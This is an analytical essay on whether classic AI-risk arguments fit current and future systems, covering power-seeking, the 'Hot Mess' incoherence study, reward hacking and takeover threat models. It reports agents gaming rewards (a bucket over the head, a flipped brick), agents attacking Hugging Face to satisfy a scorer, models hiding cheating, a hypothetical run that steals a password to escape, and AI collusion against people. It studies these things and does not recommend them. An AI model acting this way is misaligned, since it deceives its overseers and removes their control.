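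*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* notes that the philosopher Adam Bales, among others, questions whether AI systems will be maximizers. An agent can avoid exploitation without a complete ranking of its options. Suppose a program prefers a large bag of apples to a small one but has no view on how either compares with a loaf of bread. A trader could offer it the loaf for the large bag, then the small bag for the loaf, and leave it worse off. The program can prevent this, without ranking the loaf against either bag, by refusing anything worse than what it has already given up.

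Consistency also doesn't determine what an agent values. A utility function can rank complete histories of the world, as in Gallow's model, and those histories include the agent's own actions. An agent that always tells the truth and stops when asked could be maximizing a utility function that ranks histories where it does so highest. The paperclip maximizer conquers the world because it values an outcome that more resources can always improve, and an agent can be consistent without having a goal like that.

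Yudkowsky and Soares make an argument that doesn't depend on the theorem. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review of their book, quotes their claim that a mind trained to succeed "is being trained to want". A chess program protects its queen because doing so helps it win, and in that sense it behaves as if it wanted to win. Companies are now training agents to succeed at work, which should produce similar behaviour over a much wider range of tasks.

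This is a better argument for worrying about real systems, since an agent needn't be a perfect maximizer to be dangerous. But the chess program tries to win only through moves on the board. It does nothing to stop its opponent from unplugging the computer, because neither its training nor its model of the world includes the plug. An agent that works on real computers can learn that it can be unplugged, so the comparison becomes more worrying as agents' tasks become broader.

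### Grasping what people mean

Russell's cancer-curing AI took its instructions literally. The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argued in 2023 that language models are much less prone to this kind of error, because they have a good understanding of morality. Thorstad illustrates their argument with GPT-4o's refusal to give everyone tumours.

Earlier systems had no such understanding. Thorstad describes an agent rewarded for keeping the number of visibly dry tomatoes low. It put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. Another agent was supposed to stack a red brick on a blue one, and its reward depended on the height of the red brick's top. It stood the red brick on end and let it fall.

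But a system can understand what people want without caring about it. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face understood that the attack was outside their task, but they were trying to satisfy a scorer.

The danger of literal obedience therefore now comes from the training score rather than the user's request. A language model usually takes a user's words as the user meant them, but a program that grades the model's work in training counts exactly what someone wrote it to count, like the one that counted visibly dry tomatoes. A model that understands its developers' intentions is also better at noticing where the score departs from them, and at hiding what it does in those cases. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's point is a strong objection to stories in which an AI takes a request too literally, but a weak one to the concern that an AI will pursue a high score.

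### A hot mess?

The classic models also assume that an AI will pursue its goal consistently. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested whether models make the same mistake each time or different mistakes. They divided a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. *Error-incoherence* is the share of error that comes from variance. Suppose two programs each estimate a £100 grocery bill many times. The first always answers £120, so all of its error is bias and its error-incoherence is 0. The second answers £80 half the time and £120 the other half, so its average is right, all of its error is variance, and its error-incoherence is 1.

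| Estimates | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always £110 | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| £90 and £110, equally often | 0 | 100 | 100% |
| £99 and £101, equally often | 0 | 1 | 100% |

Hägele and colleagues gave models science and general-knowledge questions, software bugs to fix and questions about AI safety, usually at least 30 times each. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. This was partly because harder questions take longer. But even among attempts at the same question, longer ones were less consistent, although about as accurate.

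Among models from one family, with up to 32 billion parameters, the larger ones were more consistent on easy questions but less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. The larger ones reduced bias faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the correct target sooner than they learned to move toward it consistently.

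Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Anthropic published a summary on its blog with the same conclusion.

The blogger RobertM objects in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that the measure has little to do with what people usually mean by coherence. By this definition, a rock and a broken model that gives the same answer to everything are both perfectly coherent. A very accurate model whose only errors are tiny and random is completely incoherent, like the program in the table's last row. RobertM also thinks the results on size tend to support the opposite conclusion. In another family of models, incoherence fell as size increased for four of five groups of questions, and rose slightly only for the hardest. One of the researchers replied that they had studied only how consistent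 errors were between attempts, and that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for superintelligence.

The result on longer reasoning also has a rival explanation. According to *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, a short chain of reasoning may be able to justify only one or two of the possible answers to a question, while a long chain can justify more. Longer attempts would then vary more because of the questions, regardless of which model was answering.

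The measure can also miss the case people fear most. Suppose a model behaves perfectly in 99 runs out of 100, and in the other it steals a password and carries out a plan to escape. If harm counts as 1 and no harm as 0, the error is 0.01, of which bias² is only 0.0001. The model's error-incoherence is therefore 99%, even though the harmful run was coherent from start to finish.

Inconsistency between runs offers some protection against a plan that depends on many runs. If 20 copies of a model each had a 95% chance of keeping a secret, and decided independently, all 20 would keep it only about 36% of the time. But developers will probably try to reduce the inconsistency, because it also makes models worse at their work. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several answers reduced variance in proportion to the number of answers. They point out that averaging is seldom possible for actions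 in the world, since an agent usually can't undo one attempt and try again.

### Counting goals or counting plans

The theorems about power count possible goals, but training doesn't choose a goal at random. Turner, whose own theorems use such counts, now argues that nobody can predict dangerous behaviour without making assumptions about how an AI selects its plans. He calls this the AI's psychology, by which he means anything that affects what the AI does next. The world determines which plans are possible and how much success an AI would sacrifice by keeping to safe ones, but whether the AI accepts that sacrifice depends on its psychology.

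Rob Bensinger argued in 2023 that the danger lies in the task. He considers a plan picked at random from all those that would succeed in some superhuman project, such as running a copy of a human brain on a computer at high speed, with shorter plans more likely to be picked. He thinks that carrying out such a plan would very probably kill everyone, whoever had written it. Turner points out that this claim is about most successful plans, whereas instrumental convergence is about most goals. He adds that picking at random, with a preference for short plans, is itself an assumption about how an AI would choose.

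How an AI chooses among plans can greatly affect how dangerous it is. Suppose 1,000 plans would succeed at a task and only ten of them are safe. An AI that chose at random would pick a dangerous plan 99% of the time. If training had made it 1,000 times as likely to pick any given safe plan as any given dangerous one, it would pick a safe plan about 91% of the time. If none of the plans were safe, no amount of training would help, because the danger would come from the task itself.

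One of Turner's readers replies that counting the possibilities can still be a good first explanation. The reader's example is two equal containers of gas joined by an opening with a sliding door. A person who closes the door will almost certainly not trap more than 55% of the gas on one side, because very few arrangements of the particles are that uneven. A machine that tracked every particle could do so, but a person could not. The disagreement is therefore about whether training is more like the machine or the person.

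Developers test models and correct the faults they find, so training is not blind. But it can still select for something close to the intended goal. Thorstad mentions an agent that learned to open chests with keys and then, in places with plenty of keys, collected keys and ignored the chests. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training with evolution, which favoured organisms that reproduced but led to people who crave ice cream. Kraus answers that evolution had no engineer who could pause it, try out test cases and make corrections. This is a real difference, but engineers can use it to correct only the faults that show up in their tests.

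### One machine or many

Bostrom's paperclip maximizer has no rivals, but Kraus thinks there could easily be billions of capable AI agents by the time a superintelligence appears, and that the superintelligence might struggle to defeat them. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that if people can't steer any of these agents, the agents could cooperate with each other and leave people out. Kraus answers that alignment may be easier than Yudkowsky and Soares think, and needn't be perfect to prevent widespread collusion.

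The number of agents matters less than whether they fail for the same reasons. Suppose there are ten AI systems, each with a 10% chance of being badly misaligned. If those chances are independent, the chance that all ten are misaligned is one in ten billion. If the ten are copies of one model, it is 10%. Amodei thinks reality may be closer to the second case, because companies use similar training methods and there may be very few base models.

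If the ten systems were independent, however, there would be about a 65% chance that at least one was misaligned. Amodei warns that even a few bad systems could do great harm with technologies that favour the attacker, whatever the good ones did. Having many separate systems would make a united takeover less likely, but it wouldn't necessarily prevent a catastrophe.

### Today's models are not the final form

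Critics who point out that present systems bear little resemblance to a paperclip maximizer can make the opposite mistake of assuming that future systems will resemble present ones. In November 2026 Christiano, who helped to invent the method of training models on human feedback and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. He cited a test of freelance jobs that take a person about ten hours. According to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), AI systems did under 2% of these jobs acceptably a year earlier and about 40% by the time he spoke. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he sees no evidence of a slowdown coming in the next four years.

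Training on long tasks could make agents more goal-directed. Suppose an agent needs 1,000 steps to build a website and receives a reward only if the finished site works. If each step has a one in 1,000 chance of ruining the job, the agent succeeds about 37% of the time. Cutting that chance to one in 10,000 raises its success rate to about 90%. Training therefore strengthens whatever keeps the agent on course, such as remembering the aim, checking its work and finding a way round obstacles. Some obstacles will be bugs and others will be rules, and the agent earns the same reward for getting round either unless the grader penalizes breaking rules.

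Cohen (2026), in *The loss of control of AI*, argues that agents trained to maximize long-term reward have an incentive to secure complete control over that reward if they can be confident of succeeding, which would require blocking human control. He discusses remedies including making agents pessimistic, having them imitate people and making them care only about the near future. All appear to make an agent less capable, so competing companies have a reason to avoid them.

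Turner's warning about his own theorems applies here, because a network trained with rewards may pursue something other than reward. Christiano thinks there is now good evidence that models do learn to pursue high scores. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he says there is a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Fakti.bg's *Paul Christiano* (2026) summarizes the argument, which begins with models that look for loopholes to earn more reward. When developers penalize cheating, some models learn to hide it better. They may then come to treat the rules, and the people who impose them, as obstacles. A system powerful enough to remove those obstacles permanently would have a reason to do so.

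The introduction to his lectures compares this path with the Hugging Face attack, which it says lacked two escalations. The agents didn't see people as obstacles to overcome, and they had no ambition to take over completely. Cheating would need both escalations to become a takeover, so the incident supports the beginning of Christiano's argument much better than the end. An agent that cares only about its grade on a short task gains nothing from ruling the world after it has been graded. It would need to care about later scores as well, or have a task so long and a grader so strict that seizing power was its best chance of passing.

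Christiano's timing also depends on how quickly AI speeds up AI research. According to Zvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano gave a "reasonable chance" that within a year companies would produce systems much better than people at almost everything. He says he has no model that yields a probability of takeover, but he would expect roughly even odds if companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could, which he hopes they won't. Infobae notes that in September he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three. These are one expert's judgements, but even the lower figures are far too high to dismiss just because today's assistants are polite.

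Hägele and colleagues divide bias into the gap between a model's behaviour and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what people intended. They believe the second gap was negligible in their tests, but they worry that it would come to dominate where developers specify the objective badly, because more capable models would make fewer errors of every other kind. A model that pursued only its score would be much like the machine in the thought experiments, since it would have a single goal and take its grader literally.

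| Assumption | Present systems | What would make it truer |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | Models play characters with many motives, and training can shift them | Much heavier reward training, which could build goals that no character has |
| Maximization | Agents work hard at tasks but sometimes stop, ask or refuse | Rewards that keep rising with results and carry no penalty for the means |
| Literal obedience | Models usually grasp what a request means, but some exploit their graders | Graders that a model can fool and people can't easily check |
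| Coherence | Errors vary between attempts, especially when the model reasons for longer | Training on longer tasks, where an agent has to stay on course to earn anything |
| Goals drawn at random | Training selects goals, though not precisely | New situations in which the intended goal and a similar one lead to different actions |
| One machine | Several companies run many copies of a few models | One company pulling far ahead, or copies that fail together and cooperate |
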